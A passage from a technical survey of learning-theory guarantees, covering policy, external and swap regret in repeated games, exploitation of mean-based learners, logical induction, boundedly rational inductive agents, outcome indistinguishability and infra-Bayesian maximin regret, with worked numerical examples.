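De Farias and Megiddo use the same game to show where ordinary experts algorithms go wrong. Against any fixed sequence of the opponent's moves, defecting is better in every round, so a learner with low external regret defects nearly all the time. No learner can keep both external and policy regret low against Tit-for-Tat. Each time the learner cooperates, it gives up at least one point by not defecting, so its external regret is at least the number $n$ of times it cooperates. Tit-for-Tat then cooperates at most $n+1$ times, so the learner earns at most $T+4(n+1)$ points, compared with $3T$ for always cooperating, and its policy regret is high if $n$ is small. Low policy regret therefore doesn't guarantee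 low external regret. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, say more generally that an agent who minimises policy regret can easily have high external regret, and they call this a problem for models that take low external regret as a sign of rationality.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) goes further and denies that external regret has any natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. This seems slightly too strong. In a repeated game where payoffs depend only on the two players' current actions, the best constant action against the opponent's overall frequencies of play over $T$ rounds gives the learner at least its maximin value, the most it can secure on average against any opponent. So a learner with low external regret earns at least its maximin value per round, less a vanishing amount, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee is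 absolute, but it can be weak. In the prisoner's dilemma the maximin value is 1, which is what the learner gets by defecting against Tit-for-Tat.

De Farias and Megiddo's own algorithm follows each chosen expert for a stretch of rounds that grows every time it picks that expert. It credits an expert only with the reward it earned while being followed, and in the $i$-th stretch it picks an expert at random with probability $1/i$. The first of their two results needs no assumptions. With probability 1, the algorithm's long-run average reward is at least the long-run average that each expert earned during the rounds when the algorithm was following it. An expert that plays a maximin strategy therefore serves as a floor comparator. But a learner that opens with A in the two-action example also satisfies this guarantee, since every expert then does equally badly.

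The other result requires the opponent to be flexible, meaning that an expert's average reward over the next $s$ rounds approaches a fixed number as $s$ grows, at some minimum rate and regardless of what happened before. The algorithm then does as well in the long run as the best expert would have done on its own. Tit-for-Tat is flexible towards both "always cooperate" and "always defect". An opponent that cooperates until the learner first defects, and then defects forever, is not flexible. The algorithm is certain to defect at some point, and cooperation is worthless after that. Flexible opponents can have longer memories than the bound of Arora and colleagues allows, and they include many that behave like finite automata, but the result is purely asymptotic and doesn't limit how long the learner might have to wait.

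### An opponent that knows the learning rule

An opponent that knows the learning rule can exploit a learner without reacting during the game, by planning the whole sequence of payoffs in advance. Suppose action L has payoff 1 for 500 rounds and then $-1$ for 500, while R's payoff is always 0. A learner that opens with L and then plays whichever action has the higher running total will gain 500 points and lose them all, since L's total stays above zero until the last round. Each constant action also ends with 0, so the learner's external regret is zero. Its policy regret to constant actions is also zero, since the payoffs don't depend on what it does. Yet switching from L to R at the halfway point would have earned 500.

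Measuring regret against a larger reference class reveals this. There are 2,000 plans for 1,000 rounds that switch between L and R at most once, and the learner's regret to the best of them is 500. Hedge run over these plans has a regret of at most about 123 (payoffs here span two units, which doubles the earlier bound), so it is guaranteed at least about 377 points in expectation. The guarantee weakens as the opponent changes course more often. If the class allows ten switches, the regret bound rises to about 330. With fifty, it is about 627, which exceeds the 500 points available to a perfect switcher when L yields 1 in half of the rounds.

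Common versions of Hedge and EXP3 also follow totals. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) calls such algorithms mean-based, meaning that whenever one action's total falls more than $\gamma T$ behind another's, the algorithm plays the trailing action with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. In the paper, the learner is a buyer facing a seller who offers one item per round. The buyer's value for the item is drawn afresh each round. Half the time it is 1/4, and otherwise it is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1. The best fixed price earns the seller $T/4$ over $T$ rounds.

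The seller can earn more by giving the item away in the first half of the game to anyone who bids 1, then charging 1 for it in the second half. The buyer keeps a separate running total for each value. With a value of 1, it bids 1 throughout. With a value of 1/2, it gains 1/2 per round in the first half and loses 1/2 per round in the second, which is the L/R example at half scale, so it also bids until the end. With a value of 1/4, it loses three times as much per round in the second half as it gained in the first, so it stops after two thirds of the game. The seller collects $T/6$ before that point and $T/6$ after it, or $T/3$ in total. Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller who offers more options can extract almost the entire expected value from any mean-based buyer, using a single scheme that works for every distribution of values. In the example that is nearly $T/2$, almost twice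 what the best fixed price earns.

Braverman and colleagues defend this buyer, which pays 1 for something worth 1/2, because it may have no way to know whether the expensive rounds are the new norm or an anomaly. But they show that a better algorithm exists. When the buyer's value is 1/2, it should also have low regret towards the way it would have played with a value of 1/4. By copying that behaviour and quitting after two thirds of the game, it would have kept two thirds of the surplus it had built up. If a buyer has no such regret towards any lower value, no seller can earn more from it than the best fixed price would bring in, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round.

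Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extend the question to arbitrary two-player games between a learner and an optimizer who knows how it learns. They compare the optimizer's payoff with the Stackelberg value $V$, the most the optimizer could expect in a single round by announcing a mixed action and letting the learner best-respond. If none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning never better than some mix of the others, the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to $V$ per round against any learner with low external regret. Sometimes it can get much more. The following game is adapted from theirs. The optimizer picks the row, the learner picks the column, and each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first.

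| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid, which gives the optimizer $-2$, and if it plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average. But suppose the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that opens with Left and then plays whichever action has the highest running total. Left's total reaches five points by halfway and falls back to zero within five rounds of Bottom. Mid's total is then close to $-500$ and returns to zero only at the end of the game. So the learner plays Right for the last 495 rounds, and the optimizer earns 990. The learner's final total is zero, the same as it would have gotten from its best constant actions, Mid and Right,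 so its external regret is zero.

Swap regret registers the problem. It compares the learner with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another, under the best rule $\pi$ for making such replacements:

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_{t=1}^T\left(r_{\pi(i_t),t}-r_{i_t,t}\right)$$

Here $i_t$ is the action the learner played in round $t$ and $r_{i,t}$ is the reward action $i$ would have earned. In the example, replacing Right with Mid would have earned 495 points. Deng and colleagues prove that a learner with low swap regret limits the optimizer to $V$ per round, plus a vanishing amount. If swap regret is low, each action $b$ the learner plays must be close to a best response to the optimizer's average behaviour in the rounds where the learner plays $b$. The optimizer therefore can't have earned more in those rounds than it would have by announcing that average behaviour openly.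 A standard construction by Blum and Mansour turns any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret.

If the learner has only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret, so the optimizer can't exceed $V$ either. So although the L/R learner gave up 500 points, its opponent didn't necessarily gain anything. Low external regret also keeps the optimizer from exceeding $V$ in constant-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

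### How much an optimizer can gain in practice

Two preprints from October 2026 examine how large an optimizer can make these advantages. For zero-sum games, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, use the example of a goalkeeper who learns which way to dive from a kicker's record. The kicker's surplus, meaning any gain beyond the value of the game, is the goalkeeper's loss, so it cannot exceed the goalkeeper's regret. If the kicker scores whenever the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and never otherwise, a goalkeeper using Hedge concedes at most about 589 more than the expected 500,000 goals in a million kicks. The surplus can still be of order $\sqrt T$, even when the learner's feedback is noisy. With noisy feedback and the usual learning rate, an optimizer that knows the update rule can extract that much if the learner's average response settles somewhere the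 optimizer can exploit.

Games that are not zero-sum have no such cap, but finding the best plan in them may be hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient optimizer can always come within a small fixed amount per round of what the best sequence of actions earns. The result covers mean-based learners that respond quickly enough to differences in totals, including Hedge with suitable learning rates. It protects a learner only weakly, because it concerns finding the best plan in specially built games with many actions, while the seller's scheme and the two-stage plan above are easy to find and already take a large share.

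The optimizer also needs to know what kind of learner it faces. A low-regret guarantee leaves the learner some freedom to mislead an optimizer that is still trying to find this out. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes a learner that sets a limit on its regret and uses that allowance to act against the optimizer's attempts to explore, while formally keeping its guarantee.

### Which regret registers which failure

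The table gives the learner's regret over 1,000 rounds in each of the four examples, which show how the notions of regret differ. Policy regret here is measured against constant actions, and regret against the one-switch comparators is calculated from the history as it happened.

| Learner | External regret | Swap regret | Regret to one-switch plans | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with the fatal action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 999 |
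| Always defects against Tit-for-Tat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,996 |
| Follows totals in the L/R example | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Follows totals in the three-column game | 0 | 495 | 505 | 0 |

All four failures would show up as policy regret relative to one-switch plans. Arora and colleagues show that a learner can keep even this regret sublinear if the environment's memory is bounded, as it is in every row except the first. But their bound is useful only over many rounds. For two actions, losses between 0 and 1, and $m=1$, its main term is about 118,000 over a million rounds. Over 1,000 rounds it is about 950, which is almost the maximum possible regret of 1,000.

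No definition of regret solves the problem of a fatal first move. Policy regret measures what the learner lost, but no algorithm can keep it small in every such environment, and the remedies are all assumptions about the environment. Camara and colleagues list bounded memory, the ability to recover from mistakes (a condition studied by Ryabko and Hutter), and the ability to reset the problem. Before its first move, a learner that can't tell whether its mistakes will be recoverable can't check whether any of these assumptions holds.

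A comparator class can also set too low a standard for a learner that knows more than its comparators. An informed agent can meet the usual standards of external or swap regret while using its information erratically, which harms anyone who relies on it to behave sensibly. Camara and colleagues propose inferring what the agent knows from how its behaviour would change under different policies, and including that information in the standard. This works for an agent with unused knowledge, but it doesn't help a learner that is outmatched because it lacks knowledge.

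Low swap regret also doesn't protect the learner's payoff. It limits the optimizer to the Stackelberg value, which may be nearly all of the available payoff. Suppose a buyer always values the item at 1/2 and the seller posts a price of 0.499 in every round. The buyer's best response is to accept every time. If it does, all four of its regrets are zero, but over 1,000 rounds it earns 1 point while the seller earns 499.

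## What inexploitability by traders promises when no trader can compute the truth

Tit-for-Tat and the seller gained or withheld points by responding to the learner's habits. An opponent can also win by computing more than the learner can, even if nothing in the environment reacts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers a guarantee for a reasoner in this position, one that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements long before it could prove or refute them. The reference class is a set of traders who bet against those probabilities, and the guarantee is that no trader in the class can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount.

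### Prices, proofs and traders

The reasoner treats each sentence of a formal language as a share that pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day $n$ it posts a price $\mathbb P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 for every sentence $\phi$, and it must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%.

By day $n$, a deductive process has published a finite set $D_n$ of sentences known to be true. Each set contains all the earlier ones. In the standard example, $D_n$ holds every sentence that can be proved in at most $n$ characters from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. A plausible world on day $n$ is any way of labelling all sentences true or false that follows the logical rules for words such as "and" and "not" and agrees with $D_n$. Early on, many plausible worlds contradict arithmetic because $D_n$ does not yet include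 the theorems that would rule them out.

Each day a trader submits an order, which fixes how many shares of each sentence it buys or sells as a function of all prices up to that day. The trader is efficiently computable if it can write down its order for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. Its orders must also vary continuously with prices, because sentences can be about the market itself. For example, the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" is true and worth buying when its price is below 50 cents, and false and worth selling otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price, whereas one that tapers its orders to zero as the price nears 50 cents stops trading there.

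To see whether a trader is winning, add up its cash and the value of its shares in each plausible world. If $T_i$ is its trade on day $i$ and $\mathbb W(\cdot)$ gives the value of a holding in world $\mathbb W$, the trader exploits the market when the set

$$\left\{\mathbb W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb W\text{ plausible on day }n\right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the market prices "$1+1=2$" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the process publishes the sentence on day $t$, the trader has never risked more than $t/2$ dollars, and from then on its net worth grows by 50 cents a day without limit. It therefore exploits the market. A trader whose possible losses also grow without limit does not, however much it wins.

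Traders can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that pays \$5 for ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten shares of $\psi$ at 30 cents. Once the deductive process outputs "$\phi$ or $\psi$", the twenty shares are together worth at least \$10 in every plausible world, even if neither sentence has a proof.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and the reasoner behind such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

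### Sentences that look random to every trader

Consider a sequence of sentences $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ that a computer can write down efficiently and that the deductive process eventually settles, though perhaps extremely late. To test the sequence for patterns, give each sentence a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, using any efficient procedure that may also take past and current prices into account, continuously. The weights must have an infinite sum. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if, for all such weights,

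$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}\;=\;p$$

where $\theta_i$ is 1 if $\phi_i$ is true and 0 if it is false. With weights of 0 and 1 only, this means that no efficient way of picking out sentences finds true ones more often, or less often, than $p$. The theorem is that a logical inductor's prices then approach this frequency:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb P_n(\phi_n)=p$$

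The proof shows that if prices did not converge to $p$, a trader could exploit them. Suppose the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ is below $p-\varepsilon$ infinitely often. The trader buys on those days, but never holds more than one share in total whose outcome it has yet to confirm. The sizes of its purchases are weights of the permitted kind, so in the long run a fraction $p$ of its shares pay out. It pays at most $p-\varepsilon/2$ for each share. Once it has bought enough shares, its net worth in every plausible world is at least $\varepsilon/4$ times the number bought, minus \$1 for the unconfirmed share. This lower bound grows without limit, while the trader's possible losses are bounded. If the price is too high infinitely often, a trader that sells can do the same.

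Garrabrant and colleagues give an example using the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that nobody could compute the decimal digit of $\pi$ in position $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ for any but the smallest $n$. Let $\phi_n$ state that this digit is a 7. Assuming these digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ approaches 10 cents as $n$ grows. The deductive process may settle the sentence only long afterwards, when its price goes to 0 or 1 dollar.

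A sequence in which every sentence is a theorem is pseudorandom with frequency 1, so its prices approach \$1 however long the proofs are. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. A logical inductor learns by day $n$ to expect one of these three outputs on input $n$, even if running the program on that input would take until long after day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. So prices can be right about facts that no trader could compute in time, provided the facts follow a pattern that is easy to write down.

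### A bettor who can compute a thousand digits

As far as anyone knows, the binary digits of $\pi$ in the same remote positions have no such pattern. Let $\phi_n$ now state that the binary digit in position $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ is 1. If the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 1/2, the prices approach 50 cents.

Suppose a bettor can compute 1,000 of these digits, all late enough that the prices lie between 49 and 51 cents. The bettor buys one share when the digit is 1 and sells one when it is 0. Each bet earns between 49 and 51 cents without risk, for a total of about \$500. With 100 shares per digit, the total would be about \$50,000. The market satisfies the logical induction criterion throughout. Its log loss on the 1,000 digits is about 1,000 bits, the same as a fair coin's, whereas a forecaster that knew the digits would have had zero loss. The criterion guarantees that the prices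 miss no efficiently computable pattern in the long run, but not that they are close to the truth.

An efficiently computable trader can make the same \$500. A table of 1,000 digits fits into a short program, so some trader in the class has the right digits written into it, bets on them and stops. This isn't exploitation, because the gain is limited. The class also contains a trader for each of the other $2^{1000}-1$ possible tables, and the reasoner can't tell in advance which table is right. The bettor's computing power matters only if the betting continues, because the table runs out after 1,000 digits. A bettor who could compute every digit would keep earning about 50 cents on each, and would exploit the market if it belonged to the class.

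Beating these prices may take very little extra computation. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every sentence in a cluster is true exactly when one remote digit of $\pi$ is even. The frequency of true sentences never converges, so the basic theorem doesn't apply. An extended version considers only selections spread out enough for earlier outcomes to be known before the next one arrives. It implies that the prices of these sentences also approach 50 cents if the digits are hard to predict. If prices are already near 50 cents by the cluster of 1,000, a bettor who can compute that cluster's digit could make about \$500 by trading one share of each sentence in it.

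The growing clusters also make the forecasts look badly calibrated, just as the doubling runs of the coin did. The share of true sentences among those priced near 50 cents is about 90% or more at some times and about 10% or less at others. A very simple rule would have fixed the coin's forecasts, but there may be no efficiently computable rule that fixes these.

### No deadline and no limit on losses

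The criterion constrains only long-run behavior. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. For instance, its price for every sentence could be zero on day 23. A trader that bought a million shares of "$1+1=2$" that day would gain a million dollars, and the criterion would still hold.

It is also impossible to compute in general how long the reasoner needs to learn. Suppose a computable function gave a deadline for every sentence $\phi$ and every $\varepsilon$, such that if $\phi$ has a proof, its price stays above $1-\varepsilon$ after the deadline. To find out whether a sentence has a proof, one could search for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. If a proof exists, the search finds it, and no deadline is missed. If none exists, the price settles below \$1, as another of their theorems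 shows, so it eventually misses a deadline for some small $\varepsilon$. The search would therefore decide provability for every sentence, which no algorithm can do. Faster learning about particular sequences is still possible, but no computable schedule covers all sentences. With Hedge, by contrast, it was easy to calculate that a thousand weak experts begin to help after about 34,500 rounds.

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct does have a limit on losses at every finite time, though hardly a useful one. It combines all the traders into one fund, in which the $k$-th trader on a list, trading with a budget of $b$ dollars, has weight $2^{-k-b}$. Each day it finds prices at which the fund can gain at most a tiny amount in any world. Suppose these amounts add up to no more than \$1 over all days. Since no trader can lose more than its budget, the weighted losses of all the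 traders together can't exceed \$2. A winning trader's weighted gain is therefore at most \$3, and its actual gain is at most

$$3\cdot 2^{\,k+b}\ \text{dollars}$$

The weights play the same role as a prior in a Bayesian mixture. With a budget of \$1, the twentieth trader has a limit of about \$6.3 million, and the hundredth has a limit with 31 digits.

### Choosing an option instead of setting a price

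A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't choose actions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) develop a related standard for an agent that does. They note that maximising expected reward using a logical inductor's probabilities fails, because those probabilities needn't be sensible for actions the agent doesn't take. Their standard therefore never refers to what an untaken action would have earned.

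In round $t$ the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one, estimates its reward as $e_t$ and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis also names an option in each round and promises a reward $h_t$. The reference class is a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within a certain time. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it satisfies two conditions. It must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

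$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\;\le\;0$$

It must also have grounds for rejecting any hypothesis that promises more than its own estimate infinitely often. To gather them, it follows the hypothesis in some set $M$ of test rounds and keeps a record of how the rewards compare with the promises:

$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t)$$

As the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis, the hypothesis's test record must fall towards minus infinity. The agent therefore can't dismiss a high promise after one disappointing test, or without testing it.

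Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a choice between two options in each round $t$. One pays the binary digit of $\pi$ in position $2^t$, and the other pays a known amount $x_t$. A learner can satisfy the first condition and still behave in silly ways, such as always betting on the digit and alternating between estimates of 0 and 1.

Suppose the hypotheses also include one that always recommends the sure payoff and promises exactly $x_t$. The payoff always matches the promise, so this hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least $x_t$. Suppose another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than one half. If the agent's choice of test rounds is unrelated to the digits, following this hypothesis earns one half on average, so its record rises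 and the agent must eventually estimate at least what it promises too. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn the larger of $x_t$ and one half on average. An agent that can't predict the digits can do this only if, in all but a vanishing share of rounds, it takes the sure payoff when that exceeds one half and the digit when it doesn't.

If $x_t$ alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, the agent earns about 650 points in 1,000 rounds once it has learned this. An agent that could compute the digits would earn about 775 by taking the digit whenever it was 1 and the sure payoff otherwise.

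### A guaranteed payoff

The argument about the sure payoff works for any option with a known minimum. Suppose every decision includes an option that pays at least $l_t$, and that an efficient procedure can find this option and compute $l_t$. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in the long run the agent's average reward is at least the average of $l_t$. If a hypothesis recommends the option and promises $l_t$, the option always pays at least that much, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. As with a floor comparator, the guarantee is absolute, and it holds however powerful the environment is.

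The guarantee holds even when the environment knows the agent's program. In one of the paper's examples, the agent chooses between a certain 1/2 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it must learn to take the certain 1/2 in almost every round. If it does so for 1,000 rounds, it earns 500 points, while the second option's payoffs in those rounds add up to 1,000. Its external regret is therefore 500, although it could not have earned more by making the same choice in every round.

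Oesterheld and colleagues argue that minimising regret can mean giving up reward. Suppose the agent takes option A with probability $p$, and the environment sets A's reward to $\frac14+\frac p2$ and B's reward $\frac p4$ higher. Always taking A earns 0.75 a round with a regret of 0.25, whereas always taking B earns 0.25 with no regret. By the theorem on guaranteed payoffs, a deterministic agent that satisfies their standard must earn at least 0.75, because A yields that much whenever such an agent takes it.

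Oesterheld and colleagues' standard is less demanding than low regret when an agent needs to be unpredictable. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies computes the agent's choice in advance and wins every round. Neither heads nor tails has a guaranteed payoff above zero. An agent whose estimates shrink to zero can earn nothing forever and still satisfy both conditions, because every hypothesis that promises more fails its tests. Hedge would earn about half a point per round, as long as the opponent can't see its random draws. But if the agent could also choose to let a hidden coin decide, it would have to average at least half a point per round, since it must do as well as any option whose rewards are random draws with a known mean. Oesterheld and colleagues don't require randomisation because they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on whether the environment can foresee the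 agent's random numbers.

As with logical induction, there is no bound on how long these guarantees take to hold. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that holds an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its account balance if that is smaller. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward, and the agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that none stays out of money forever. One suggested allowance is $1/(n i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, which is only about 24 points over a million rounds.

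But a hypothesis with a small allowance may take a very long time to win its first round. Suppose one option always yields 0.5 and another always yields 0.6. The first hypothesis on the list recommends the 0.5 option, the tenth recommends the 0.6 option, each promises exactly what its option yields, and no other hypothesis promises anything. The tenth can't win until its balance exceeds 0.5, which takes about $3\times10^{21}$ rounds. An allowance of $1/(\sqrt n\, i^2)$ also satisfies the proof's conditions and shortens the wait to about 660 rounds, but it raises the limit on overestimation over a million rounds to about 3,300 points.

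### Why the learner must be stronger than its reference class

An agent of this kind needs more computing power than the hypotheses it is judged against. Suppose the class contains every hypothesis that a computer can evaluate in time $O(g(t))$, meaning within a constant multiple of $g(t)$ steps in round $t$. Suppose also that there are infinitely many rounds in which the agent has at least two options and its estimate is below 1. Oesterheld and colleagues' second theorem states that no algorithm can then run the agent in time $O(g(t))$.

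To prove it, suppose some algorithm could. A hypothesis could then run the same algorithm to find out what the agent will choose. Whenever the agent has at least two options and an estimate below 1, this hypothesis promises 1 and recommends an option the agent won't take. In all other rounds it promises 0. The hypothesis belongs to the class and promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often. But the agent never follows the hypothesis when it promises 1, so the agent never gathers grounds for rejecting it and fails the second condition.

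The two assumptions exclude trivial cases. With only one option, there is no other choice to recommend, and when the estimate is 1, nobody can promise more. The agent needs little extra computing power. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the auction can run in time $O(g(t)\,q(t))$, where $q$ can grow as slowly as one likes, provided it can be computed quickly.

A similar argument shows that no efficient algorithm can compute the prices of a logical inductor. It uses the earlier sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents", with a new version for each day. A trader that could compute the market's prices efficiently could determine each day whether the sentence was true. It would buy when the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents a share each time. By limiting its unsettled bets, it could bound its possible losses and so exploit the market,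 which no efficient trader can do to a logical inductor.

An environment only as powerful as the learner may therefore already lie outside the class. If the opponent runs a copy of the learner's program, no hypothesis in the class can predict it by running that program. Some hypothesis might still find a pattern in the opponent's moves, but there is no guarantee that a pattern exists. Oesterheld and colleagues examine the case where two of these agents play each other. Each is guaranteed at least the most it could secure with a single fixed action. Little else is determined, since for almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than this amount, there are two such agents whose play comes arbitrarily close to it. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, two agents could each end up with about 3 points a round by cooperating, or barely more than 1.

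### Forecasts that a class of tests can't tell from the truth

The guarantees so far concern what a class of traders or hypotheses can gain. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, instead examines whether a given class of tests could tell the forecasts from the true probabilities. Nature draws an individual $x$, such as a loan applicant, and then an outcome that is 1 with the true probability $p^*(x)$. A forecaster gives its own probability $p(x)$, which can be used to draw a simulated outcome. A test takes the individual and one outcome, real or simulated, and accepts or rejects the pair.

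In the simplest version, which *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) restates, the test has no access to the forecasts themselves. Write $o^*$ for the real outcome and $o$ for the simulated one. The forecasts are indistinguishable from the truth, up to $\varepsilon$, if every test $d$ in the class satisfies

$$\Big|\Pr[d(x,o^*)\text{ accepts}]-\Pr[d(x,o)\text{ accepts}]\Big|\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

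Other versions give the tests access to the forecaster, which makes them harder to pass. How much passing shows about a forecaster depends on the class of tests, since even forecasters who know nothing can pass some of them.

For a decision-maker confined to the same class, passing every test is nearly as good as knowing the truth. Take a rule that chooses an action for each individual, where every action turns out either right or wrong. Consider the test that accepts a pair whenever the rule's action is wrong for that outcome. If this test is in the class, the error rate that the forecasts predict for the rule is within $\varepsilon$ of its real error rate. Now let the decision-maker adopt the rule $a$ with the lowest predicted error rate, and let $b$ be any other rule whose test is in the class. With $E$ for real and $\tilde E$ for predicted error rates,

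$$E(a)\;\le\;\tilde E(a)+\varepsilon\;\le\;\tilde E(b)+\varepsilon\;\le\;E(b)+2\varepsilon$$

Knowing the true probabilities could therefore improve the choice among these rules by at most $2\varepsilon$. If a rule uses the forecasts, for example by lending to anyone whose forecast is above 60%, the class must include tests that take the forecasts as input.

This is the most favourable reading of a guarantee relative to a weak class, and it applies even when the forecasts are far from the truth. Suppose half of 1,000 loan applicants will repay, but identifying them requires a calculation that no test in the class can perform. Each applicant's true probability of repaying is 0 or 1, yet a forecast of one half for everyone passes every test. A lender gains 3 points if a borrower repays and loses 2 if not. Lending to everyone yields 500 points, as the forecasts predict, and no rule available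 to the lender would do noticeably better.

If a rival bank can do the calculation and lends to the 500 applicants who will repay, the others go to the first lender, which loses 1,000 points. The forecasts were indistinguishable from the truth for the original applicants, but the lender now faces a different group, selected by a rule outside the class. If this happens repeatedly, a lender that satisfies Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions could fall back on refusing every loan, so its average profit can't stay below zero in the long run. But the rival can hold that average at zero by taking only one in three of the applicants who will repay.

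## Infra-Bayesian guarantees when hypotheses describe only part of the world

The lender in the last example can't describe its rival's calculation, but it knows that refusing a loan costs nothing. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory that provides guarantees for learners with this kind of partial knowledge of their environment. Each hypothesis constrains some of what the environment does and leaves the rest open. The guarantee requires one such hypothesis to be true, a much weaker condition than realizability, which requires a hypothesis that describes the environment completely.

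### Credal sets and maximin value

An ordinary hypothesis gives each action one probability distribution over outcomes. A partial hypothesis instead gives each action a credal set, which is a closed convex set of distributions. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. For example, "this coin has at least a 60% chance of heads" corresponds to the set of all distributions whose probability of heads is between 0.6 and 1. The probability may change from one toss to the next within that range.

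Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, used credal sets to generalise the bandit problem, in which a learner picks one of several arms in each round and sees only what that arm produces. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the idea to problems where a single action can be a whole plan for an episode of many steps. In each round, the environment picks a distribution from the credal set of the learner's action, and it may base its pick on everything that has happened so far. An environment obeys a hypothesis $M$ if it never picks a distribution outside these sets. The value of an action $a$ under $M$ is its expected reward in the worst case,

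$$f^M(a)=\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb E_{o\sim\mu}[r(a,o)]$$

and the maximin value $V_M$ is the value of the best action, $\max_a f^M(a)$. The learner's regret to $M$ is

$$\text{Regret}_T(M)\;=\;\max_{\theta\text{ obeys }M}\left(T\,V_M-\mathbb E_\theta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,o_t)\right]\right)$$

The first term is a fixed number that doesn't depend on what any comparator earned on the same rounds. Low regret therefore gives an absolute guarantee that, if the environment obeys $M$, the learner's expected total is at least $T\,V_M$ minus the regret. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that the learner must then do about as well as the most favourable one guarantees.

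Regret to the best action in hindsight can set a much higher standard. Suppose arm A always averages exactly 0.6 points, arm B always gives 0.9, and the learner's only hypothesis is "A averages at least 0.6, whatever has happened before". Always choosing A earns an average of 6,000 points over 10,000 rounds. This policy has zero regret to the hypothesis, although always choosing B would have earned 9,000. If the learner's class also included the true hypothesis "B averages at least 0.9", low regret would require nearly 9,000 points.

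Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain why one might accept the lower standard. The usual response to an unrealizable environment is a relative guarantee over a class of strategies, which they call an agnostic guarantee. These guarantees are hard to obtain outside simple settings. In supervised learning, agnostic learning can be computationally intractable even when realizable learning is easy. In reinforcement learning, agnostic learning usually needs an impractical amount of data.

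Appel and Kosoy cite a result in which regret to the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode. In matching pennies, for example, a learner may need about a million episodes to find the secret string of 20 moves, which the best plan in hindsight uses from the start. Maximin regret doesn't include the resulting loss unless some hypothesis in the learner's class specifies the string. So part of the advantage comes from using a weaker benchmark, and Kosoy and Pathak describe the worst-case value of the true hypothesis as an easier target than the best hypothesis in hindsight.

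### A bet against a better predictor

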